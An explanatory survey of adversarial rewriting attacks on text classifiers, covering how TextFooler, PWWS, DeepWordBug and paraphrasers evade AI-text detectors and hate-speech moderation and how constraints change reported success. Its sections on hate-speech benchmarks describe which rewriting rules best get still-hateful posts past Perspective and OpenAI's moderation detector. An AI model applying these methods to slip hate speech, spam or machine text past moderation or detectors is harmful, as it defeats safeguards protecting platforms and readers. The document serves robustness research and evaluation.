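# Automated rewriting to evade text classifiers: how the limits placed on a rewrite change its success

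## What classifiers read in a text, and what limits a rewrite

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social platforms use them to find hate speech and misinformation, and teachers use them to guess whether a language model wrote an essay. People can reword their text to get past a classifier, as spammers have long done. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) mention in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that spammers disguise typical spam words and insert words that usually appear in legitimate mail.

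A simple program can reword a text by swapping a few words for synonyms, while a language model can rewrite the whole text with different words, order and sentences. Researchers who test a classifier with such rewrites call the rewriting an attack and whoever runs it an attacker, even if that person built the classifier. How often an attack works depends heavily on what the rewriter is allowed to change, and studies set very different limits.

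The classifiers fall into two groups. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Content classifiers label a text by what it says, for example as false, hateful or fraudulent. The same rewriting methods work on both, but "success" means something slightly different for each.

### From a text to a score to a decision

Nearly every classifier reduces a text to one number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Biggio and colleagues, g(x) is the score of a text x, and the classifier f labels x malicious if g(x) is zero or more and legitimate otherwise.

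*MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-text detector that uses a small neural network to turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text at a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The detector keeps eight reference points for human writing and eight for machine writing. Its score is the difference between the text's best match among the human points and its best match among the machine points. It compares this score with a threshold to classify the text as human or machine writing.

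The choice of threshold strongly affects how often a detector wrongly flags human texts. Han and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest average of two rates on validation data, the share of human texts classified correctly and the share of machine texts classified correctly. On RAID, a large benchmark of human and machine texts with ready-made attacks, their detector then caught 93.84% of the machine texts but cleared only 82.52% of the human ones. It therefore wrongly flagged more than one human text in six, which is too many for a university to accept.

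Studies therefore often fix the false positive rate before measuring detection. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of positive texts (here, machine texts) that the classifier catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of negative texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, show how to set this threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for half of the untouched human documents. They then measure everything on the other half. Other studies use a different false positive rate. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives its RAID results at 5%, where any detector catches at least as much as it would at 1%, so those results can't be compared directly with results at 1%.

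AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This makes it useful for comparing detectors but somewhat misleading for judging attacks. Shill and Nandi ran machine texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and compared their scores with those of unaltered human texts. For Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable the words are to a pair of related language models, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, even though the share of machine texts detected at a 1% false positive rate fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

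The two results are consistent. AUROC counts every pair of human and machine texts, including the low-scoring machine texts that Binoculars was already missing, while the detection rate depends only on how many machine texts score above a high threshold. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the machine scores more uniform. That can raise the lowest scores, which increases AUROC, and still push some of the highest below the threshold. The detection rate matters more to anyone who acts on flags.

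Studies of content classifiers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attacked texts that the classifier gets wrong. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, but not all studies do. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50% when only those 80 are counted. It is 60% when all 100 are counted and the 20 existing mistakes are treated as successes. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, which is 40% in this example.

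### The cues, and which classifiers depend on them

A cue is any property of the text that shifts a classifier's score. The smallest cues are characters. Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, so replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" changes the model's input even though the two letters look identical on the page. Any classifier built on a language model is vulnerable to this substitution unless it cleans the text first.

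Older spam filters and many simple content classifiers rely mainly on single words. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) gives the standard linear form, g(x) = w·x + b. Each feature of the text, such as the presence of a word, has a weight in w. The classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds, then adds a constant b, called the bias.

Likelihood-based detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and machine text tends to use words to which the model assigns high probabilities. DetectGPT measures how far the likelihood of a text drops after small changes to its wording, Fast-DetectGPT computes the same kind of quantity in a single pass, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models.

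Style and structure (sentence length, syntax, register, paragraph coherence) matter most for trained detectors, which learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. One of them, RADAR, was trained against a paraphraser built to evade it. The cues a trained detector has learned are hard to identify because nobody specified them, so researchers infer them from how the score changes when the text changes.

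Factual content differs from the other things a classifier might read, because the text alone rarely settles whether a claim is true. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested how well style can be used to judge truth. They had a language model add short answers to news articles, labelled the answers true or false by hand, and retrained a strong style-based detector to tell the two apart, which it did with 71% accuracy. When they instead added and removed negations in human-written articles, the detector's accuracy was 53%, close to chance, with two changes per article and 65% with six. The same kind of detector could spot a single machine-written sentence inside a human article with high accuracy, so it was better at detecting machine authorship than false claims. Schuster and colleagues recommended moving towards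 fact-checking systems, which use factual content by comparing claims with outside evidence.

### The attacker's problem

Let x be a text with true label y that the classifier labels correctly. Let C(x) be the permitted set, meaning all the rewrites of x that the rules allow. The attacker's problem is:

find x′ in C(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define the rules as yes-or-no tests on the pair (x, x′), called constraints. A rewrite is in the permitted set if it passes them all. Biggio and colleagues use a single constraint, a maximum distance from the original. Their attacker pushes g(x′) as low as possible within that distance, because a defender can catch a rewrite that scores just below zero by moving the threshold slightly. In spam research, the distance is often the number of changed words. *Security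 Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains that a heavily modified spam message conveys the spammer's point less well.

Limits on a rewrite range from very tight to very loose. The table illustrates the main levels with an invented film review whose true label is "negative".

| Level | What the rewriter must respect | "The film was dull and far too long." |
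|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | The page looks the same | The same sentence, with a Cyrillic "а" in "far" |
| Typos | A reader can recover each word | The film was dul and far too long. |
| Synonyms | Sentence structure stays; often a cap on changed words | The movie was boring and far too lengthy. |
| Sentence edits | Each sentence keeps its meaning | Far too long, the film was also dull. |
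| Free rewriting with a similarity floor | A similarity score stays above a minimum | It dragged on, and little in it held the attention. |
| Only the true label | Still a negative review | Save your money and stay at home tonight. |

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, place the main division in the middle of this range, between attacks that modify tokens one by one, which keep the document's syntax, and paraphrasing, which does not. Enforcing a minimum similarity requires a measure, and a common one compares the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. Telling a language model to "keep the meaning" is not a constraint in this sense, because nothing rejects a rewrite whose meaning has changed.

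A similar scale exists for attacks on any kind of classifier, including image classifiers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish five situations. The attacker may have to make a change that no human could detect, preserve the content of a given input, produce anything that looks unsuspicious, produce anything that carries a certain payload, or face no limit. Spam is an example of the fourth, because the message must deliver its advertisement but doesn't have to preserve any particular original text. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an undetectable change and could not find a compelling one, although much of the early research studied that case. The looser limits in the table are therefore probably closer to what real attackers face, at least for spam and propaganda,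 where the sender cares about the message and not the wording.

### Why more freedom can hurt

Suppose one rule allows everything that another allows, and more, so that C₁(x) is contained in C₂(x). Then

min { g(x′) : x′ in C₂(x) } ≤ min { g(x′) : x′ in C₁(x) },

because the best rewrite under the tight rule is still available under the loose one. An attacker who always finds the lowest-scoring rewrite can never lose by having the limits relaxed. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a paper reports the opposite, and they treat it as a sign that the attack got stuck somewhere. The evaluation checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes the same test: if a larger budget for changes doesn't raise the success rate, suspect the attack before praising the classifier.

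The argument requires the sets to be nested, but the levels in the table may not be. For example, a synonym rule forbids misspellings that a typo rule allows. The two rules permit different changes, so either could produce more successful rewrites.

Even when the sets of permitted changes are nested, a real attacker searches them imperfectly. Biggio and colleagues saw this when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by adding keywords to the files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Against a neural network, the same search, which follows the slope of the score downhill, often stopped after a few steps because the score was flat. Adding a term that pulled the search towards legitimate-looking files got it moving again, although the permitted changes were the same.

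A second difficulty is dilution: relaxing a rule can permit more rewrites that evade the classifier while lowering their share of the total. If 20 of 100 permitted rewrites evade, a random pick succeeds 20% of the time. If a looser rule permits 10,000 rewrites, including the original 100, and 500 of them evade, there are 25 times as many successful rewrites, but a random pick succeeds 5% of the time.

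Language models don't choose wording at random, which can make a rewrite more or less likely to evade a classifier. Their rewrites favor certain phrasings, and a classifier may already treat those as cues. Shill and Nandi conclude from their DIPPER results that the paraphraser added its own signature to the text rather than removing the original generator's.

An invented linear spam filter, for example, has a bias of −1.0 and flags any text that scores above 0. One message contains four cues: the word "winner" (weight 2.0), the word "free" (1.5), the word "claim" (1.0) and a shouted one-line structure (0.8).

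| Version | Sum | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.0 | 4.3 | flagged |
| Synonyms for two words | 0.5 + 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.0 | 2.0 | flagged |
| Free rewrite | 0.5 − 1.0 | −0.5 | passes |
| Free rewrite with a new cue | 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.0 | 0.4 | flagged |

Under the synonym rule, "winner" becomes "recipient" (weight 0.5) and "free" becomes "complimentary" (weight 0.7). Suppose the list of permitted synonyms has none for "claim". That word then stays, and so does the message's structure, so the score can't fall below 2.0. An unrestricted rewrite can remove every feature that raises the score except "recipient", and it passes the filter at −0.5. But if the language model also adds a stock marketing phrase to which the filter gives a weight of 0.9, the score rises to 0.4 and the filter flags the message.

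The two failures, at 2.0 and at 0.4, have different causes. In a linear classifier, each change lowers the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other changes, so 2.0 is the lowest score the synonym rule permits, and a better search would not help. At 0.4, the permitted set does contain a rewrite that evades the classifier, but the language model didn't produce it. A success rate counts both as failed attacks, so it doesn't show whether the rule or the search caused the failure.

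### Feedback and the number of tries

Feedback and the number of tries often change along with the constraint. In guided rewriting, the attacker uses the classifier's output to choose rewrites or train the rewriter, while in unguided rewriting the attacker works without that output. Biggio and colleagues usefully separate feedback, which they list under what the attacker knows, from what the attacker may change. If each try independently evades the classifier with probability p, at least one of k tries evades it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

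For the diluted sets above, the formula gives a success rate of 89% under the tight rule and 40% under the loose one, with ten tries each. With fifty tries, the loose rule reaches 92%. A study that compared ten tries under the tight rule with fifty under the loose one would wrongly credit the looser rule for a gain that came from the extra tries. The two factors also depend on each other, since ten candidates are of little use to an attacker who can't tell which of them evades, unless he can send all ten, as a spammer can.

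A larger query budget helps some search methods more than others. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) raised the budget for several word-level attacks and found that some kept improving, though more and more slowly, while others levelled off early because they never reversed a bad choice. Morris and colleagues found that constraints also affect how attacks compare. One synonym attack had a higher published success rate than another, but a lower one when both were held to the same constraints.

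Free rewriting is especially prone to this mixing because it is easy to ask a language model for another attempt. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), language models paraphrased true and deceptive statements to flip a classifier's label. They had up to ten attempts per statement, and each new request included the earlier attempts and the classifier's responses. This design is sensible for comparing models with human attackers, who did the same task, but it can't show how much of the success came from the freedom to rephrase rather than from repeated attempts and feedback.

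### When a changed verdict is not an error

The formal problem above compares the classifier's verdict on x′ with y, the true label of the original, so it assumes that the rewrite keeps that label. If the rewrite changes the true label, a changed verdict is correct. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) makes the same point about the "should-be" output, stating that an attack that alters it defeats its own purpose.

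For AI-text detectors, the assumption mostly holds automatically, because the label describes where the text came from. Machine text rewritten by a machine is still machine text, however much its wording or meaning has changed, so a detector that labels it human is wrong.

Content labels depend on a text's meaning, so a rewrite that changes the meaning can also change the correct label. A hateful post that a language model has made polite may no longer be hateful, and a false report may no longer be false if the rewrite removed its false figure. In such cases, a classifier that lets the text through is correct, and counting the result as an evasion is a mistake.

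Even tightly constrained rewrites can change how people label a text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people texts from nine word-substitution attacks, all of which had fooled a classifier of positive and negative reviews. The readers gave 28.14% of the texts a different label from the original's. They also disagreed with the official label on about 11% of unaltered reviews, so roughly 17 percentage points are attributable to the attacks. Readers matched the original label 55.4% of the time for the two worst attacks, barely better than guessing, and 87.5% of the time for the best one.

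A rewrite with fewer limits can more easily change the text's true label, such as whether a post is hateful. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark of hate-speech detectors, counts an attack as successful when the detector predicts "non-hate" for the modified text, and in one of its attacks a language model paraphrases the whole post. In a later replication, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), such paraphrases succeeded about 80% to 92% of the time, and their average similarity to the originals was about 0.45 to 0.57, where identical texts score 1. Those figures alone aren't enough to tell how many of the paraphrases were still hateful. Some may not have been, since *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which tried paraphrasing as a defence, reports that language models often neutralise hateful intent when they paraphrase.

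Even a rewrite that preserves meaning can change a text's correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label from Modern to Early Modern.

People and machines increasingly write together, which makes provenance labels harder to assign. LLM-DetectAIve, a detector described in *CoCoNUTS* (2025), has four classes instead of two: human text, machine text, machine text made to sound human, and human text polished by a machine. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) treats the machine's involvement as a matter of degree. If a student drafts an essay and a language model rewrites half of it, a yes-or-no label is partly a convention, and a detector that labels the essay human is wrong only if the study counts such essays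 as machine text.

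## Word substitution and rule-based edits, and the effect of stricter rules

Word substitution replaces single words and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If every replacement is a true synonym, the text keeps its meaning, so a classifier that changes its label has made a mistake. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers relied on this reasoning to build the best-known attacks of this kind, and they often reported success rates above 80%. Other researchers then checked the replacements and found that many were not synonyms.

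### How TextFooler works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which later studies use as the standard example. TextFooler has no access to the classifier's inner workings, but it is a form of guided rewriting because it receives a label and a confidence score for each text it submits.

It begins by ranking the words. Write F_Y(X) for the score that the classifier gives to the correct label Y of a text X. TextFooler deletes each word w in turn and records how far that score falls:

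I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If deleting the word is enough to change the label from Y to some other label Z, TextFooler also adds the rise in Z's score, F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X). Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film was dull and far too long" a score of 0.92 for "negative" and 0.08 for "positive". With invented scores, three of its words might rank like this:

| Word deleted | Score for "negative" | Importance |
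|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.40 | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04 |
| long | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| film | 0.91 | 0.01 |

TextFooler skips function words such as "the" because replacing them would break the grammar. It then takes the most important remaining word and looks for up to 50 replacements by comparing single-word embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites near each other, so TextFooler uses a "counter-fitted" set that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

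The candidates then go through two filters. The first removes those that are a different part of speech from the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and rejects the candidate if the sentence embeddings of the old and new versions are not similar enough.

TextFooler then tests the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. In the example, "boring" might leave the score for "negative" at 0.90, "drab" at 0.71 and "muted" at 0.58. None flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "muted". It then moves on to "long", where "lengthy" lowers the score to 0.47, and returns "The film was muted and far too lengthy."

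"Boring" barely changed the score because it was the best synonym on the list. "Muted" worked better because it means something milder. A search that favors large changes in the score will tend to pick the loosest synonyms the filters allow, so a few bad candidates can badly distort the text's meaning even if most of the list is good.

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained as a classifier. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on single-sentence film reviews by changing 16.7% of the words, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on longer reviews by changing only 6.1%. It was somewhat less effective on fake news, where accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. TextFooler could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but had much more trouble making a fake one pass as real, which is what a propagandist would want. Classifiers have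 changed a great deal since 2019, so these figures are now mainly useful for understanding the attack.

The ranking step matters most. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence-similarity filter from the full attack lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 6.2%, an early sign that the filter wasn't rejecting much.

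TextFooler also depends on feedback from the classifier it attacks. Two older kinds of neural network still labelled about 85% of the long reviews correctly after TextFooler had altered them to fool BERT. *HateBench* reports that TextFooler's edits to hate speech also worked less well on a classifier they weren't made for. Its researchers trained an imitation of Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, and used TextFooler to alter posts to fool the imitation. The altered posts fooled the imitation 99% of the time, but the real Perspective only 47%.

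### Variations on the same procedure

Other attacks follow the same general plan but change one step. The genetic attack changes the search. It keeps a population of altered texts, combines the more successful ones and makes further substitutions in the results, so it can recover from a poor early choice, whereas TextFooler never revisits its choices. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short reviews and TextFooler's own search on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed about 3,200 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's.

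PWWS instead takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It chooses which words to replace first based on the importance of each word and the effect of replacing it. Attacks such as BERT-Attack and BAE get their candidates from a masked language model, which predicts the words that could fill a given position in a sentence. These candidates usually fit the sentence, but they can change its meaning. For example, "brilliant" and "dull" both fit the gap in "The film was ___."

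The attacks also differ in how strictly they check the result. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list the checks on meaning:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 8 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings | Maximum distance between the two words |
| PWWS | WordNet | None |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity of at least 0.5 and sentence similarity of at least 0.878 |
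| BERT-Attack | 48 words predicted by BERT | Sentence similarity, with a minimum of 0.7 or lower |

The genetic attack's distance limit can be converted into a similarity limit and compared with TextFooler's. If u and v are word embeddings of length 1 and θ is the angle between them, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. The genetic attack allows a squared distance of up to 0.5, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Its rule for words is therefore considerably stricter than TextFooler's.

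TextFooler also applied looser rules than its paper describes. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum word similarity, but Morris and colleagues and Chiang and Lee both report that the value applied was 0.5. The part-of-speech filter is supposed to stop nouns and verbs from replacing each other, but Chiang and Lee report that it allows this. This probably explains one of the errors that Jin and colleagues found in their own output, where "a man with headphones is biking" became "a man with headphones is motorcycle".

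*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports a success rate above 90% but acknowledges that some of its candidate substitutes are not synonyms of the original words.

Word substitution, as in the RAFT attack, also works against AI-text detectors. A bad synonym may make a reader suspicious, but it can't change the text's true label the way it might for a film review.

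### Rule-based edits

Rule-based edits apply a fixed change without checking whether the result reads well. DeepWordBug finds the important words much as TextFooler does, then misspells them by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting characters. TextBugger mixes typos with synonyms. A misspelling can turn a familiar word into one that the classifier doesn't recognise, while a human reader mentally corrects it.

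Typos can remove a cue that depends on a single word, but they can't change sentence length, the order of a text's points or its claims. A spell-checker run before the classifier can also reverse many typos. Swapping the word order disturbs the syntax but keeps every word, so a linear filter based on single words would give the reordered text the same score.

In *HateBench*, DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, got 73% to 78% of hateful posts past three detectors, compared with about 97% for TextFooler. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the 2026 replication, found that DeepWordBug still succeeded 71% of the time on the original posts against omni-Moderation, a newer detector from OpenAI.

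### Four kinds of constraint, and whether attacks satisfy them

By 2020, word-substitution attacks were hard to compare because each used different rules for what counted as an acceptable rewrite. Morris and colleagues sorted these rules into four classes.

| Class of constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
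| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Several words become strings of wrong letters and symbols |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Not every attacker needs to meet all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs good grammar, but someone uploading a pirated book may not need to hide the changes, because the people who download it may know about them and not mind. Researchers claimed that their synonym attacks met the constraints on semantics, grammaticality and non-suspicion, and many of these attacks also limited the number of changed words.

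Morris and colleagues tested these claims on TextFooler and the genetic attack. They asked ten people to rate, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), whether the changes to each text preserved its meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one altered review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

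Jin and colleagues had also asked people to judge TextFooler's output, with much better results. Their judges gave it 0.91 out of 1 for similarity on short reviews. The difference may come largely from the question they asked, which was whether the two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. Asking directly whether the meaning stayed the same is the better test.

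Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by the genetic attack. Many were mistakes people rarely make. Across about 3,100 texts, the number of errors with "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

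Readers could also often tell that something was wrong. Shown a shuffled mix of original short reviews and versions altered by TextFooler, they classified 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. They spotted 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged 19% of the genuine ones. So a moderator would miss a single altered review fairly often, but would probably notice a batch from the same source.

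### What happened when the rules were enforced

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with stricter filters. They based the new similarity limits on people's judgments. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping one for the other would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. From the answers, they set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then applied that limit and generated texts at several levels of sentence similarity. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning survived. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that makes LanguageTool report a new error.

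Its success rate against BERT collapsed on all five datasets. The last two in the table test whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | TextFooler's success | TFAdjusted's success | Meaning rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
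| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

Readers also found the altered texts harder to pick out, with their accuracy falling from 69.2% to 58.8%.

Under the strict rules, a better search recovered almost none of the lost success. The genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of the short reviews and TextFooler's search on 10.6%. Changing the search changed the success rate by one to four percentage points under either set of rules, while changing the rules changed it by about eighty. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser rules.

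The three new filters reduced the attack's success by very different amounts. On short reviews, removing the grammar check raised TFAdjusted's success only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the sentence filter raised it to 28.7% and removing the word filter raised it to 52.9%. On long reviews, removing the word filter raised success to 87.1%, slightly above the original TextFooler, even though the attack still had to meet a seemingly strict sentence similarity threshold of 0.98. One possible reason is that changing a single word barely changes a sentence's embedding.

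### How many of the synonyms were synonyms

Chiang and Lee found that most candidate replacement words were unsuitable even before any filtering, whereas Morris and colleagues had blamed weak filters. Chiang and Lee used an existing collection of attacks on a BERT classifier trained to sort AG News stories into four topics. PWWS had fooled the classifier 57.25% of the time and TextFooler 81.39%, before any check that the replacements were valid.

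PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of synonyms, without working out which meaning of a word applies. For "recommend", WordNet lists "commend" for the meaning in "I recommend this film" and "urge" for the meaning in "I recommend leaving early", and PWWS draws from both in either sentence. In one story it changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos". Of the 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in its successful attacks, only 20.2% had a replacement that matched the meaning in context. Another 75.4% had a synonym of the wrong meaning, and about 4% had a different form of the same word, such as a verb turned into a noun.

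These are shares of words, and the share of fully valid texts must be different, because PWWS replaced about 6.4 words in each text that fooled the classifier and one bad replacement can spoil a sentence. If each replacement had an independent 20% chance of being right, fewer than one text in ten thousand would have had all of them right. The real share is surely higher, because some texts needed only one change and errors probably cluster in particular texts, but it can't be calculated from Chiang and Lee's figures.

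The other sources of candidates did worse. For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee took the 30 best candidates from three sources and classified them with WordNet:

| Source of 30 candidates | Right meaning | Wrong meaning | Other form of the word | Antonym | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
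| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

On average, the word list TextFooler uses contained one correct synonym for every four or five words TextFooler tried to replace. For the word "team" in a story about a private rocket, the candidates included "machine", "appliance" and "chore", and TextFooler chose "remit".

This count probably understates the share of acceptable candidates, because a replacement that any reader would accept still goes in the last column if WordNet doesn't list it. Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate those words. However, the examples they print make it hard to believe that the true share is high.

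They then tested the filters and found weaknesses that also affect TFAdjusted. Word similarity separated correct synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly. It was poor at separating correct synonyms from synonyms for a different sense of the word, scoring 0.627 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance, because "vote" and "voted" are closer together in the embeddings than many real synonyms. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 therefore removes good synonyms and keeps changes of tense and number.

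Sentence similarity was hardly better at detecting changes in meaning. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that it stayed at roughly 0.8 or above even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones. Many attacks set their minimum similarity close to 0.8.

The grammar checker, LanguageTool, often missed incorrect changes of tense. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues had found that TFAdjusted introduced no new grammatical errors, but they measured this with the same tool they used to filter its output, so the result was bound to be zero. TFAdjusted did produce ungrammatical headlines, such as "Venezuela Prepares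 for Chavez Recall Voted".

### Protecting the words that matter

Similarity limits apply equally to every word. Another approach is to identify the words that determine the true label and forbid the attack to change them. The *HateBench* team tried this after three of its members read a sample of the altered posts and judged whether each was still hateful towards the same group. Excluding attacks that paraphrased the whole post, between 71% and 100% of the posts were, depending on the detector and the attack. Most of the rest failed because the attack had changed the words that named the group. A post that no longer refers to any group isn't hate speech in the usual sense, so these were not real evasions.

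The team then ran TextFooler again and allowed it to change only words that do not refer to identity groups. That was the whole restriction, and the rest of the attack stayed the same. Success fell, but more of the successes were genuine. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often the attack produced a post that was still hateful and got past the detector:

| Detector | Rule | Success rate | Still hateful | Both |
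|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Any word | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% |
| Perspective | Identity words protected | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | Any word | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | Identity words protected | 95.5% | 96.2% | 92% |
| TweetHate | Any word | 97.5% | 85.7% | 84% |
| TweetHate | Identity words protected | 95.2% | 100% | 95% |

The last column comes from samples of only about 30 posts each, so small differences in it mean little. But for Perspective and TweetHate, the stricter rule appears to have made the attack better at producing posts that evade the classifier and are still hateful, which is what a real attacker would want, even though the overall success rate fell. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so when it is allowed to change identity words, it often stops at a version that is no longer hateful without looking for one that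 still is.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated the comparison on three sets of 120 posts. In all nine combinations of detector and set, protecting identity words lowered the success rate and raised the share of words changed. These are the results for a fresh sample drawn from the original dataset:

| Detector | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.883 → 0.767 | 12.7% → 16.8% | 307 → 444 |
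| omni-Moderation | 0.917 → 0.833 | 11.4% → 18.8% | 218 → 374 |
| TweetHate | 0.991 → 0.928 | 13.5% → 15.5% | 207 → 240 |

A stricter rule leads to more changes, probably because of TextFooler's ranking step. *HateBench* found that identity words usually influence the detector more than other words do, so TextFooler would normally replace them first. If it can't, it has to replace several words that each have a smaller effect. Suppose a post scores 1.8 above a detector's threshold, replacing the identity word would lower the score by 1.5, and replacing any other word would lower it by 0.5. TextFooler needs two changes if it may replace the identity word and four if it may not. The attack fails on some posts because they don't have enough other influential words.

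On Perspective, the extra changes made under the restriction lowered average sentence similarity from 0.861 to 0.832. The restricted rewrites were therefore worse by the usual automatic measures, although they better preserved the hatefulness that defined the task. A cap on the number of changed words would instead have pushed the attack towards changing the few words that most needed to stay unchanged.

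Protecting identity words also showed an improvement in OpenAI's detector that the unrestricted test had hidden. On the original posts, unrestricted TextFooler had a slightly higher success rate against omni-Moderation (0.991) than against the older text-Moderation (0.974). With identity words protected, its success rate was lower against omni-Moderation (0.825) than against text-Moderation (0.955). The replication attributes the difference to unrestricted TextFooler changing so many identity words that omni-Moderation may have been right not to flag the results.

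The replication also found that *HateBench* had not fully enforced its rule that all three detectors must flag every post before the attack. For OpenAI's detector, the team had selected posts with a lower threshold than the one it used to judge success, so 6 of the 120 posts counted as evasions before the attack changed any words. On the fresh sample, with matching thresholds, success rates were about six percentage points lower on average, though some of that gap may be chance because the sample was so small.

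### How much of the success depended on unenforced rules

How much a stricter rule reduces an attack's success depends on the rule. The early attacks were meant to preserve meaning and grammar. When Morris and colleagues used filters to enforce both requirements on TextFooler, between 84% and 94% of its successes against BERT disappeared, depending on the dataset. This is the best available estimate, but it is rough because the filters make mistakes in both directions. They reject some valid synonyms, which makes the loss look larger, and accept wrong verb forms, which makes it look smaller. A precise figure would require people to check every replacement in a large set of attacks, which none of these studies did.

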